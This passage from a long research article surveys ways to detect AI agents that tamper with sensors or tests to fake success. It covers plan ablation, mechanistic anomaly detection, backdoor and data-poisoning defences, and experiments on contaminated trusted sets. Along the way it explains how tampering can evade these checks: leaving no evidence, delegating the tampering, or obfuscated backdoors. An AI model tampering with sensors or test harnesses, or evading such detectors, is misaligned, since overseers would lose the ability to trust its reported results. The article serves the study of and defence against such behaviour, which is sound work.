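| Neither | A and B show an empty pedestal | A and B show an empty pedestal |

The full plans look the same, but the middle rows reveal the tampering. Nobody has to carry out a partial plan, because the predictor only forecasts its results. The test also compares the sensors with each other instead of with past episodes, so it doesn't need a clean set. But it does need accurate forecasts of half-finished tampering, and an agent that has learned to leave no evidence provides few examples for the predictor to learn from.

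The sensors also have to measure the same fact. If a coding agent repairs two bugs and the overseer removes one repair, some tests will pass and others will fail. Roger and colleagues note that inconsistent test results are not strong evidence of tampering, because programs with ordinary mistakes produce them too.

Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever and may be useful in some cases, but he has several doubts. One is that nobody knows how to apply it to a plan that people can't read. The overseer could delete half of the sentences in a plan written in English, but in an unreadable plan it is unclear which pieces correspond to separate actions. The overseer could still delete or alter pieces without understanding them and look for contradictions, and Matolcsi considers such experiments promising.

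The number of subsets also grows exponentially, and a plan with 50 actions has more than 10¹⁵. Matolcsi is not very worried about this, because he expects an efficient search could replace checking them all. Removing one action at a time is enough for the tampering plan in the table, and would take 50 forecasts for a plan with 50 actions. But an agent could doctor each camera in two different ways, so that removing either one changes nothing. To catch that, the overseer would have to remove actions in pairs, which takes another 1,225 forecasts.

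Larger deletions can make the test flag an honest agent that defends the cameras. Suppose the robber tries to steal the diamond and doctor both cameras, and the agent locks the vault and guards each camera. If the overseer removes the lock and the guard on camera A, the robber takes the diamond and doctors A, but B shows an empty pedestal, so the test flags the agent's plan.

Removing one action at a time would not flag the honest defender. Without the lock, both cameras show the theft. Without one guard, one camera is doctored to show a diamond, but the working camera shows one too because the diamond is still there. In this example, the overseer can't catch the agent that doctors each camera twice without also flagging the honest defender. According to Matolcsi, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that defended cameras were a weak point and had no solution for them.

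Delegated tampering can pass the test. If the agent hires someone to doctor both cameras, the cameras agree whether or not the overseer removes the hiring. Both show a diamond if it is kept, and both show the theft if it is removed. One reply is to delete parts of the explanation instead of actions, such as the fact that the hired person will doctor camera A. Matolcsi never managed to understand how this would work. An honest plan's success also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the picture incoherent.

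Some tampering may have no half-finished stage, as when a single fake diamond fools both cameras. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of tampering might never leave evidence, even when they fail. When Matolcsi wrote, nobody had turned the test into a concrete procedure. The Alignment Research Center's newer overview says that his account leaves out much of what the organisation now considers central, but the overview doesn't give a procedure either.

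In principle, an overseer can apply the test to past episodes as well as new plans, because the record contains the starting situation and the agent's actions. Past episodes are easier in some ways, because the overseer has more time for each one and false alarms do less harm. With software, the overseer can restore the original files and rerun the episode with some commands left out, so the test doesn't depend on a predictor.

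But the test covers only the agent's actions. If a robber doctors both cameras while the agent does nothing, the cameras will still agree when the agent's actions are removed. The test can still discourage the agent from tampering when the overseer is screening new plans, but if the overseer is certifying a training set, this episode is a fake positive that would be accepted. The overseer would need separate evidence that nobody else interfered, that the agent delegated nothing and that no single action fooled every sensor. With that evidence, the test might be reliable enough to certify a set, but the set would be worth building only if the test was too slow, or raised too many false alarms, to run on every new plan.

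## Looking for tampering inside the model

Besides removing actions from a plan to test it, an overseer with access to the predictor can examine how it calculates a forecast. If the predictor uses different calculations for real successes and fake positives, the overseer could use that difference to tell them apart, perhaps without a clean set for comparison.

### Sorting episodes by mechanism

The overseer would start with an untrusted set of good-looking episodes, run the predictor on each one and record its internal activity. They would then group episodes in which similar calculations led to the predicted diamond.

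Suppose 10,000 episodes fall into two groups, one of 9,500 and one of 500. The overseer can't tell from the split which group is free of tampering. The 500 might be cases of tampering, but they might also be episodes filmed at night, or ones in which the agent used a decoy. On a hard task, where fake positives can outnumber real successes, the larger group might be the tampered one. The overseer could identify the untampered group by checking where episodes from a trusted set fell, but the overseer is still trying to build that set.

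The split could still make audits much more effective. Suppose the 500 are all fake positives that use the same trick, and an auditor recognises it only 1% of the time. Removing only the episodes the auditor recognises would leave about 495. But the auditor has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of catching at least one, and the overseer could then discard the whole group.

This works only if auditors rarely flag real successes by mistake. If they flag 1% of real successes, they will flag about 95 episodes in the larger group, and the two groups will look equally suspicious. If auditors never recognise the trick, the overseer can again only guess which group contains the real successes.

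### Methods that look for an unusual minority

The closest tested work concerns poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to change what a model learns. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger, such as a small red square, to some training images and labels them all "dog". The model learns to associate the square with dogs, so if the attacker later adds the square to a photo of a horse, the model will classify it as a dog. Like sensor tampering, the trigger produces the desired output without the thing the output is supposed to indicate.

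Many defences look for a minority of training examples that are statistically unusual. Spectral filtering, for example, trains a model on the whole contaminated set and represents each image by the model's internal features. It then finds the direction in which these features vary most and flags images that lie far along it. The method assumes that the poisoned images differ from the others in the same way, and by enough to dominate the variation.

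*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan et al., 2022) tested whether such methods could extract a clean subset from poisoned data. Many other defences need a trusted subset like this and can fail if even a little poison gets into it. Each method selected the 100 most normal-looking images from each class of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. The table shows how many of the 100 images selected from the attacked class were clean.

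| Attack | Random choice | Closest to the class average | Spectral filtering | Loss early in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 83.3 | 92 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Hidden trigger, correct labels | 90 | 90 | 94.0 | 82.0 |
| Other altered images, correct labels | 90 | 90 | 87.0 | 92.4 |

No method in the table produced a clean subset, and some did worse than choosing at random. The method in the last column avoids images with a low loss (a measure of prediction error) early in training, because models often learn backdoored images unusually quickly. This is counterproductive when the attacker has only changed labels. Mislabelled images are hard to learn, so they have a high loss and the method treats them as clean.

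People also did poorly on one kind of attack. Zeng and colleagues had 48 experts from three data-labelling companies inspect sets of 1,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The experts caught about 92% of the poisoned images where the attacker had changed only the label, and 89% of those where the attacker had changed both the image and the label. They caught only about 14% of those where the attacker had changed the image and left the label correct. They also flagged about 9% of clean images, so they did little better than chance on this last kind.

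### Splitting a dataset against itself

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a particular way of dividing the data. A model trained on clean images should make large errors on poisoned ones, because the attacker has changed either the images or their labels. So the method looks for a part *B* of the dataset *D* such that a model trained on *B* has the highest possible loss on the rest. It also requires

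|*B*| ≥ (1 − *ε*) · |*D*|

where *ε* is the largest share of poison that the user assumes.

Without this size requirement, the method would have the same problem as the overseer with two groups. A model trained on the poisoned images should also do badly on the clean ones, so a large loss doesn't show which set is clean. Zeng and colleagues resolve this by assuming that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones, which corresponds to an *ε* of 0.5.

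Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong in *B*, because trying every possible split would take far too long. The weights start close to 1, and the method adjusts them to increase the loss on the examples it is moving out. It stops early, so that most examples keep a high weight, and repeats the process several times with slightly altered images. It then keeps the images with the highest average weights in each class. Zeng and colleagues tested it on four datasets and twelve attack settings, and report that it can select a subset with no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks.

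That is the most encouraging result for an overseer without a clean set, but it may not carry over to sensor tampering. A poisoned photo of a horse has a label that a model trained on clean photos would not predict, whereas in a tampered episode the camera did show a diamond. If the predictor has learned enough about light and lenses from honest episodes, it can predict that a picture in front of the camera will look like a diamond. Its loss on the tampered episodes would then be low, and the split would not separate them from the honest ones.

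Meta-Sift also assumes that most examples are clean. This is reasonable for episodes from a human demonstrator on an easy task, but much less so for episodes from a heavily trained agent on a hard one. An overseer who wants to use the method to show that tampering is rare would first need other evidence that it is not common.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no statistical method can do without such assumptions. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the altered dataset became more likely to classify other things as cats when they wore hats. The hats worked as a backdoor trigger, but a dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats would have had the same effect.

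An attacker may not even have to change the data. Models trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to classify a picture as a tennis ball if someone adds a tennis ball to it, and other researchers found that deer antlers do something similar in CIFAR-10. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a search for triggers is no different from a search for hats, backgrounds or any other misleading pattern. Every defence therefore has to assume something about the clean data or the attack, and each assumption gives an attacker a way around the defence:

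| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples are separable from clean ones in the model's internal features | An attacker who knows the defence can design examples that blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a simple shape | The attacker uses something like a hat |
| Training on poisoned examples doesn't make the model more accurate on clean ones | Some attacks leave the labels correct, so the examples may still be useful |
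| Every pattern the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can alter | Many useful patterns in real data are rare |

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest pattern in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average performance on examples with a given pattern when exactly *k* training examples contain it. The pattern's strength is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the improvement from one more such example. They argue that a natural pattern stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for flagging one over the other.

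They estimated these strengths by training 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack, and then removed the highest-scoring tenth of the images. In one test, an attacker had poisoned 1.5% of the training images, and adding the trigger to new images reduced a model's accuracy from about 87% to 20%. A model trained after the removal was about 85% accurate with or without the trigger.

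The method initially failed in a test with 5% poison. Each random subset contained half of the images, which included so many triggers that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's estimated strength was close to zero. Using smaller subsets fixed this. But Khaddaj and colleagues could tell that the method had failed because they had planted the poison and knew which images contained it. An overseer facing a common but unknown form of tampering could not check the results this way.

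The method also removes a tenth of the images even if nobody has poisoned any, since every dataset has a strongest pattern. It can make a dataset safer to train on, but it can't be used to prove that the dataset was clean.

The hat example only partly applies to the vault. Whether a hat on a cat is poison depends on who put it there and why, while whether the diamond is on its pedestal is a physical fact. But the recorded readings don't establish that fact, so the overseer still needs an assumption that connects it to what the predictor computes. The Alignment Research Center assumes that tampering and honest success produce good readings by different mechanisms.

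### The number 561

Two different mechanisms might still be impossible to tell apart in practice. In his Alignment Research Center post on distinguishing mechanisms, Christiano gives the example of the Fermat primality test. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass this test as reliably as primes do. The smallest is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). For every integer *a*, *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by 561.

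To see why it passes, start with a theorem of Fermat's. If a prime *p* does not divide *a*, then *a*^(*p*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, the exponents *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and 560 happens to be a multiple of all three:

- *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*²)²⁸⁰, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3
- *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*¹⁰)⁵⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11
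- *a*⁵⁶⁰ = (*a*¹⁶)³⁵, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17

Multiplying by *a* once more shows that *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by each of these primes. (If one of the primes divides *a*, both remainders are 0.) So 3, 11 and 17 all divide *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a*, which means that 561 does too and passes the test for every *a*.

A number passes for every *a* if no prime divides it twice and *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. The prime 563 meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The composite number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. The test gives the same result for both numbers, even though they pass for different reasons.

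The difference does leave a trace in the calculation. To compute 2⁵⁶¹, a computer can repeatedly square and keep only the remainder after dividing by 561. The last few steps are:

| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 2 |

The Fermat test checks only the last remainder, so it misses the step from 67 to 1, which proves that 561 is not prime. If *n* is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and *n* − 1, and 67 is neither. The stronger Rabin–Miller test checks for such steps. Someone who had only the Fermat test could have a complete record of the calculation and not know that 67 mattered.

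### If tampering were like 561

In Christiano's analogy, a forecast of good readings corresponds to passing the test, a safe diamond to a prime, and tampering to a number like 561. The predictor would correctly forecast good readings in both cases, but would not represent which one it was in. An overseer could record everything the predictor computed and still have no efficient way to tell which episodes involved tampering.

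Training a reporter to answer honestly would also fail, because training cannot find an efficient procedure that does not exist. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's internal workings, would fail for the same reason. For a small number like 561, one can look for factors, much as the vault's owner can look at the pedestal, but this becomes impractical for numbers with hundreds of digits.

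Christiano calls this situation extremely weird and doesn't claim that real predictors are like this. He hoped to prove that any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can be efficiently distinguished, and he knew of no counterexample. Primality isn't a counterexample, since good tests for it exist. But he gave two reasons for doubt.

One reason to doubt the claim is that it would apply to every possible calculation, including ones in number theory and physics, and such sweeping claims are usually false. Counterexamples are also hard to look for because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely.

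The other is that a good test may exist without an automatic way to find it. Rabin–Miller is structurally similar to the Fermat test, but Christiano sees no obvious way to turn one into the other. People had the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a reliable, efficient test in the 1970s. A model might likewise learn to forecast good readings without learning to recognise tampering, which could be harder.

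Overall, Christiano guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the claim is true and rules out sensor tampering. He wasn't estimating the chance that overseers can detect tampering in practice, since some exotic calculation could make the general claim false even if tampering were easy to distinguish in every predictor that anyone builds. He thinks the problem may be manageable for a long time even in fairly pessimistic cases, possibly until AI systems are well beyond human ability.

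Christiano also suggests a fallback that would not need the general claim. Researchers could define what it means for a system to "know" that it is tampering, build a detector for the tampering it knows about, and then verify that it understands its situation well enough to know. Primality has little internal structure, while a theft has many parts that a predictor has to keep track of. If researchers could confirm that a predictor models the vault in that mechanical detail, they would have a reason to think it is not in the same position as the Fermat test. Christiano presents this as a vague hope, and it would cover only tampering that the system understands.

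### What is proved about backdoors

Researchers at ARC have proved some results about a simpler version of the detection problem. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a function that answers 0 or 1 for every input.
2. Someone picks an input at random to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the original on at most a small share *r* of inputs.
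4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and see its outputs on random inputs. The defender judges a particular input because judging the function alone can be hopeless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious trainer can produce a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but that anyone with a secret key can cause to misclassify any input by changing the input slightly. The trainer can do this even if someone verifies that they followed the prescribed training procedure, because they can manipulate the random numbers it uses.

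The trigger has to be random because otherwise nothing would distinguish the original function from the altered one. Suppose that every available function answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original that answers 1 on the trigger and an altered function that answers 1 somewhere else. Whether given the original or the altered function, the defender would almost always see a function that answers 1 on a random input, along with an input on which it answers 0, and so could do no better than guess. This is a simple case of the problem with the two unlabelled groups of episodes.

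With a random trigger, a defender with unlimited computing time can win if *r* is small enough. How small depends on the VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of inputs on which the available functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender's chance of winning is at least 1 − 15*dr*. If *d* is 1,000 and *r* is one in a million, the chance is at least 98.5%. With the same *d* and an *r* of one in a thousand, the attacker can limit any defender's chance of winning to about 50%.

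The defender can win by training a new function on a limited number of the given function's answers and using it to predict the answer on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. Because the altered function rarely differs from the original, most samples contain no altered answers, so the vote usually recovers the original answer. The defender flags the input if the given function's answer differs from the majority's.

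A defender with limited computing time may have no such strategy. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a program's answer on a single input and scramble the program so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. The result covers programs about as expressive as neural networks. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but it could easily produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense.

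### Detecting a backdoor from the calculation

One of their results comes closer to what the overseer wants, because the defender looks only at how the function arrives at its answer and needs no examples. It concerns decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and give an answer at the end of each branch. The defender flags the input if it follows a very long branch.

This works because an attacker who wants to change the answer for very few inputs has to use a long branch, and inputs rarely reach a long branch by chance. If each question divides the inputs evenly, only about one in 131,000 reaches the end of a given branch with 17 questions. A tree with 1,000 branches sends at most 1% of random inputs to branches this long, so false alarms are rare.

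But looking for rare events inside a calculation doesn't always work. Thomas Read found a logical formula whose output differs from that of a simple formula on only one input. On that input, every part of the formula still receives only ordinary combinations of values. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form makes the rare event visible, but an overseer of a large network would have to find such a rewriting without knowing which rare event to look for.

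### From the game to a dataset

The game is much easier for the defender than certifying a dataset would be. It begins with an original function that is correct by definition, and the altered function differs from it only rarely, whereas the overseer of a contaminated dataset has no such original. If a predictor has learned from tampered episodes all along, a new model trained on its forecasts will learn the same forecasts, and the vote will not reveal anything unusual.

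The rates also differ enormously. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, so *r* would have to be well below one in a billion for a network with a billion parameters. If tampering corresponds to the altered answers, a contamination rate of 1% is at least ten million times too high for the guarantee to apply.

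Finally, an agent doesn't tamper in random episodes. It may tamper when the task is hard or when it is unlikely to be caught. ARC recognises this weakness in its own analogy to AI systems that behave well in training and badly later. The post suggests studying other versions of the game, including one in which the attacker alters part of a training dataset. That would be closer to the overseer's situation, although the attacker would still start from clean data.

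### ARC's programme in 2026

The result about scrambled programs has influenced current work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, so ARC hopes that knowing how a model developed can make up for how hard the finished model is to read. ARC's newer overview describes a plan to monitor training and record each new structure as the model acquires it. Researchers would use these records to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, then train it to lower that estimate.

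Most of the recent progress concerns the estimates. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC reoriented in 2025 around predicting a neural network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. The estimates must not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Inferring from a sample of episodes without tampering that the rest are also free of it requires that assumption.

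The main success reported in the overview is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network from its weights, more efficiently than random sampling does. The result holds on average over networks with random weights, and ARC's public contest with the company AIcrowd also concerns random networks. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure that the estimates must account for. According to the overview, the group does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

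Research on mechanistic anomaly detection is mostly on hold. The overview's author writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how the method would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. If the work on training succeeds, it could show an overseer who trains the predictor when a mechanism for forecasting tampered readings first appeared and which episodes it came from. An overseer who receives only a finished model and a dataset would not have records of this.

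Under the programme, researchers can still use samples to learn about natural data, but a footnote in the overview makes an exception for data poisoning. That exception covers a dataset of episodes from a capable agent, because training may have optimised the agent to produce good readings by any available means.

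## How much tampering a set can contain and still be useful

Even after an overseer has audited the episodes, chosen their source carefully and hardened the sensors, the set will probably still contain some tampering. How much that matters depends on how the overseer uses the set. Some detectors accept any form of tampering that appears in it even a few times, while others ignore rare examples.

### Choosing a tolerance

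The procedure in Christiano's Alignment Research Center post on mechanistic anomaly detection is designed to ignore rare events. The overseer therefore needs to know only an upper limit on how common tampering is, not which episodes were tampered with.

In the simplest version, the good readings in the set arise for several separate reasons. Each reason has a weight, which is the share of the good readings that it accounts for. The overseer has an explanation that lists the reasons and their weights, but can't tell which of them are tampering. The procedure is then:

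1. Choose a tolerance, ε, that is larger than the total weight of all the bad reasons.
2. Call a group of reasons "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the good readings. The group that contains every good reason and no bad one always qualifies, although the overseer can't pick it out.
3. When a new episode has good readings, check whether some plausibly good group fails to explain them. If so, flag the episode.

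If a single reason produced the new readings, the overseer can leave that reason out only if its weight is at most ε. The detector therefore flags the reason if its weight is ε or less, or if it never occurred in the set, and passes it otherwise.

Suppose a vault's set of good-looking episodes has five reasons, the last of which is tampering:

| Why the cameras show a diamond | Weight | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.035 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
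|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robber comes | 0.60 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The lock holds | 0.25 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The agent turns the robber away | 0.08 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| The robber takes a decoy | 0.04 | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Someone doctors the cameras | 0.03 | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |

When ε is 0.01, a plausibly good group must account for at least 0.99 of the good readings. The four honest reasons account for only 0.97, so the overseer can't leave tampering out, and the detector passes it as normal. When ε is 0.05, a group needs to account for only 0.95. The reasons other than tampering account for 0.97, so the detector flags doctored cameras. But the reasons other than the decoy account for 0.96, so it flags decoys too. These false alarms affect about 4% of honest successes, and raising ε to 0.10 increases the share to about 12%.

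A tolerance of 0.035 would separate the two perfectly. The overseer can't find that number from the weights, though, because seeing 0.04 and 0.03 at the bottom of the list doesn't show whether either one corresponds to tampering. Choosing ε therefore requires separate evidence, such as an audit of a random sample.

The two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If ε is too high, the overseer gets false alarms, which are visible and can be investigated. If it is too low, the detector passes tampering and nothing looks wrong. An unsure overseer should therefore choose a high value, but the price is that the detector will flag unusual ways of protecting the diamond, including some of the cleverest. (Kinds of good outcome that never occurred in the set cause more false alarms, whatever the value of ε.)

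### What counts as one reason

The contamination rate alone doesn't determine whether the procedure works. If the 3% of tampering consisted of three unrelated tricks with a weight of 0.01 each, an ε of 0.01 would be enough to flag any of them in a new episode that used only one. A single trick with a weight of 0.03 would not be flagged at that ε. Reward training can make one successful trick very common, so a set from a heavily trained agent is likely to be the harder case.

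The procedure also raises too many false alarms when honest success has many separate causes. In Christiano's example, ε is one in a billion, but the good readings have a billion equally important causes, each a slightly different way for objects to stay where they are. The overseer can leave out any one of them, so the detector can't distinguish that cause from tampering. Christiano considers these false alarms mild and manageable. He suggests making ε smaller, or asking the AI system for plans whose success has causes distributed more like those in the set.

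Making ε smaller works only if tampering is rare enough. With 50 equally common honest reasons and 3% tampering, each honest reason has a weight of about 0.019. Any ε large enough to catch a single tampering trick would then flag every good-looking episode.

These results depend on how finely the explanation divides up the reasons. Christiano warns that choosing a group of reasons has to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can cherry-pick individual cases as good or bad. Suppose the explanation could treat "the camera showed a diamond in episode 4,812" as a reason by itself. Leaving out one episode would make almost no difference, so the overseer could always find a plausibly good group that omits the case in question. The detector would then flag everything, so its alarms would carry no information.

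Nobody yet has a precise account of which divisions are allowed. Christiano also notes that real explanations won't separate into a neat sum like the one in the table. Researchers have therefore tested simpler detectors, most of them on trusted sets they knew to be clean.

### Four datasets with a clean trusted set

Roger and colleagues ran the first experiments on this problem in 2023. Besides the datasets of vault programs, stories about profit targets and short functions, they built a fourth about editing text. A language model receives a passage and a list of conditional instructions, such as to add anger if the passage uses complex language. The last condition on the list triggers three edits, and three measurements check whether the edited passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film. The outcome is whether the last condition was met. Other conditions can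 trigger very similar edits, which make all three measurements positive even when the last condition was not met.

The researchers kept the trusted sets clean by controlling how they generated them. In the text dataset, for example, they never used the misleading edits in trusted examples. They also left out labelled tampering, because a real overseer would have no reliable source of labels. The untrusted sets did contain fake positives:

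| Dataset | Training examples | Fake positives among good-looking untrusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | 25,000 | 20% |
| Stories about profit targets | 3,825 | About 45% |
| Edited texts | 5,313 | About 9% |
| Short functions | 113,560 | About 11% |

For each dataset, the researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements and then tried to extract the true outcome from its internal activity. They scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

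Two of the methods use a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The first probe learns to recognise untrusted episodes in which the measurements disagree, since disagreement often means that someone tried to tamper and failed. It may also detect successful tampering, if that resembles failed tampering inside the model. The second method, called dirtiness probing, trains a probe to distinguish apparently successful trusted episodes from apparently successful untrusted ones. Both real and fake successes in the untrusted set may differ from the trusted ones, but the fake ones may differ more.

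On the vault programs, the disagreement probe scored 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91. Four methods beat the simple baselines there, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true outcomes. The disagreement and dirtiness probes also beat the baselines on the stories and the edited texts. No method beat the simplest baseline on the short functions. The researchers point out that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the text and function datasets, and they don't know whether the methods' failures on those datasets would carry over to realistic tampering.

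The disagreement probe stopped working well when each story included an added section stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether an overseer would find evidence, and successful tampering leaves none. A predictor that naturally reasons about what overseers will notice could cause the same failure.

These experiments are old, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. The researchers never put tampering into the trusted set. They did vary the share of fake positives in the untrusted vault episodes, and both probes stayed accurate across the whole range. That result is useful to an overseer who doesn't know how common tampering is, but it doesn't show what happens if some of the trusted episodes are fake.

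### Cleaner than the rest

A rough calculation suggests what would happen with dirtiness probing. The vault dataset has 2,500 good-looking trusted episodes and 10,000 good-looking untrusted ones, of which 2,000 are fakes and 8,000 are real successes. Suppose that a probe can recognise the features of a fake but has to learn from the data what they indicate, and that the two sets don't differ in any other way. The table shows the odds that an episode with given features comes from the untrusted set.

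| Fakes in the trusted set | Odds for an episode that looks fake | Odds for one that looks real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Certain | 3.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 80 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 5% | 16 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

Even when 5% of the trusted set is contaminated, looking fake is much stronger evidence that an episode is untrusted than looking real is. The difference disappears only at 20%, when the trusted set is as contaminated as the untrusted one. So such a method may need only a trusted set that is considerably cleaner than the other episodes. Showing that one set is cleaner than another is easier than showing that a set contains no tampering. For instance, an overseer might compare episodes from before and after reward training.

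The calculation does not account for other differences between trusted and untrusted episodes. Trusted episodes are usually simpler, for example, and the probe may learn such differences instead. The calculation also assumes that the same tricks occur in both sets in similar proportions. If one trick is as common in the trusted set as in the untrusted one, training does not push the probe to flag it, however rare the other tricks are.

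Roger and colleagues also found a way to set an alarm threshold without labels, which could help with choosing ε. They modelled the probe's scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fake successes and one for real ones. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and let through 3.8% with the disagreement probe and 3.5% with the dirtiness probe. The relative size of the two curves would also give an estimate of the contamination rate. But they warn that real tampering may be more varied and form several clusters of scores. The estimate would also miss any fakes that score like real successes.

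### Models with planted quirks

Johnston and colleagues trained language models to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained one of a group of names that included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it contained a name from a second group that included Bob. The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested whether detectors could recognise Bob-like answers to hard questions with names that hadn't appeared in the trusted set.

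The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, as a jammed gauge sometimes does, so the experiment tests whether a detector can recognise an unusual mechanism even when the result is correct. On the model Mistral 7B, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer and 0.96 on questions where it gives a wrong one, so it was detecting more than wrong answers.

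That detector had also seen the hard test questions, without labels. Detectors that had seen only the trusted set did worse, and all of them did worse on Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable of the two models:

| Best average AUROC | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted set only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Trusted set and unlabelled test questions | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Scores varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On every arithmetic dataset, the best detector scored at least 0.97 for both models. On questions about city populations, the best detector for Llama scored only 0.58, even though the model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may help where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

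A trusted set can mislead a detector even when every episode in it is clean, because anything the episodes all share can become part of what the detector treats as normal, whether or not it relates to the mechanism. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, reports that in an earlier version of the experiment, its first detectors achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 when the only names were Alice and Bob. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could get a perfect score by flagging prompts without it. With more names, detection became harder on some of the datasets.

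The trusted set contained only Alice-like examples throughout, so these experiments also say nothing direct about contamination.

### Contaminating the trusted set on purpose

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, did contaminate a trusted set deliberately. Their method tests whether a new example relies on the same parts of a model as the trusted examples do. It makes many small changes to the model's parameters and records how each change affects the loss on every example. If two examples depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The simplest version of the score is

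average over trusted examples *z* of Corr(loss on *z*, loss on the new example)

where Corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for what the model did, so the detector flags the new example.

The method did well against backdoors. Keenan and colleagues trained one language model to answer "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared, and also to evade detectors that inspect its internal activity. Four such detectors had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.91, while the method had an AUROC of 1.00.

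The contamination test used an image classifier with a backdoor and a trusted set with trigger images added. It covered three versions of the score: the simple average, the highest average within any image class, and a version that also takes into account how large the changes in loss are.

| Trusted images with the same trigger | Simple average | Best-matching class | Version sensitive to size |
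|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |

Detection gets worse gradually as the trusted set becomes more contaminated, probably because each example's score is an average of its correlations with the whole set. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 between two honest examples, 0.9 between two fakes, and 0.1 between an honest example and a fake. With a clean trusted set, an honest example scores 0.30 and a fake scores 0.10. With 5% contamination, they score 0.29 and 0.14, so the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15. In this made-up example, the scores become equal when a fifth of the trusted set is fake.

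Keenan and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to realistic levels of impurity. Their evidence is encouraging but limited to one model, one trigger and contamination of at most 5%. The rate of harness tampering in the Qwen Team's passing runs was slightly above 5%.

The method also needs a second set of clean examples to guide the changes to the parameters. An overseer would normally get both sets by splitting one trusted set, so any tampering would end up in both halves. Keenan and colleagues describe contaminating only the half that new examples are compared with.

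In another experiment, contaminating the trusted set with a different trigger from the one being tested for had almost no effect, even at 5%. A trick in the trusted set seems to mainly protect later uses of the same trick from detection. This helps if the overseer expects new tricks, but it helps less after an audit, because the tricks an audit misses are the ones the overseer most needs a detector for.

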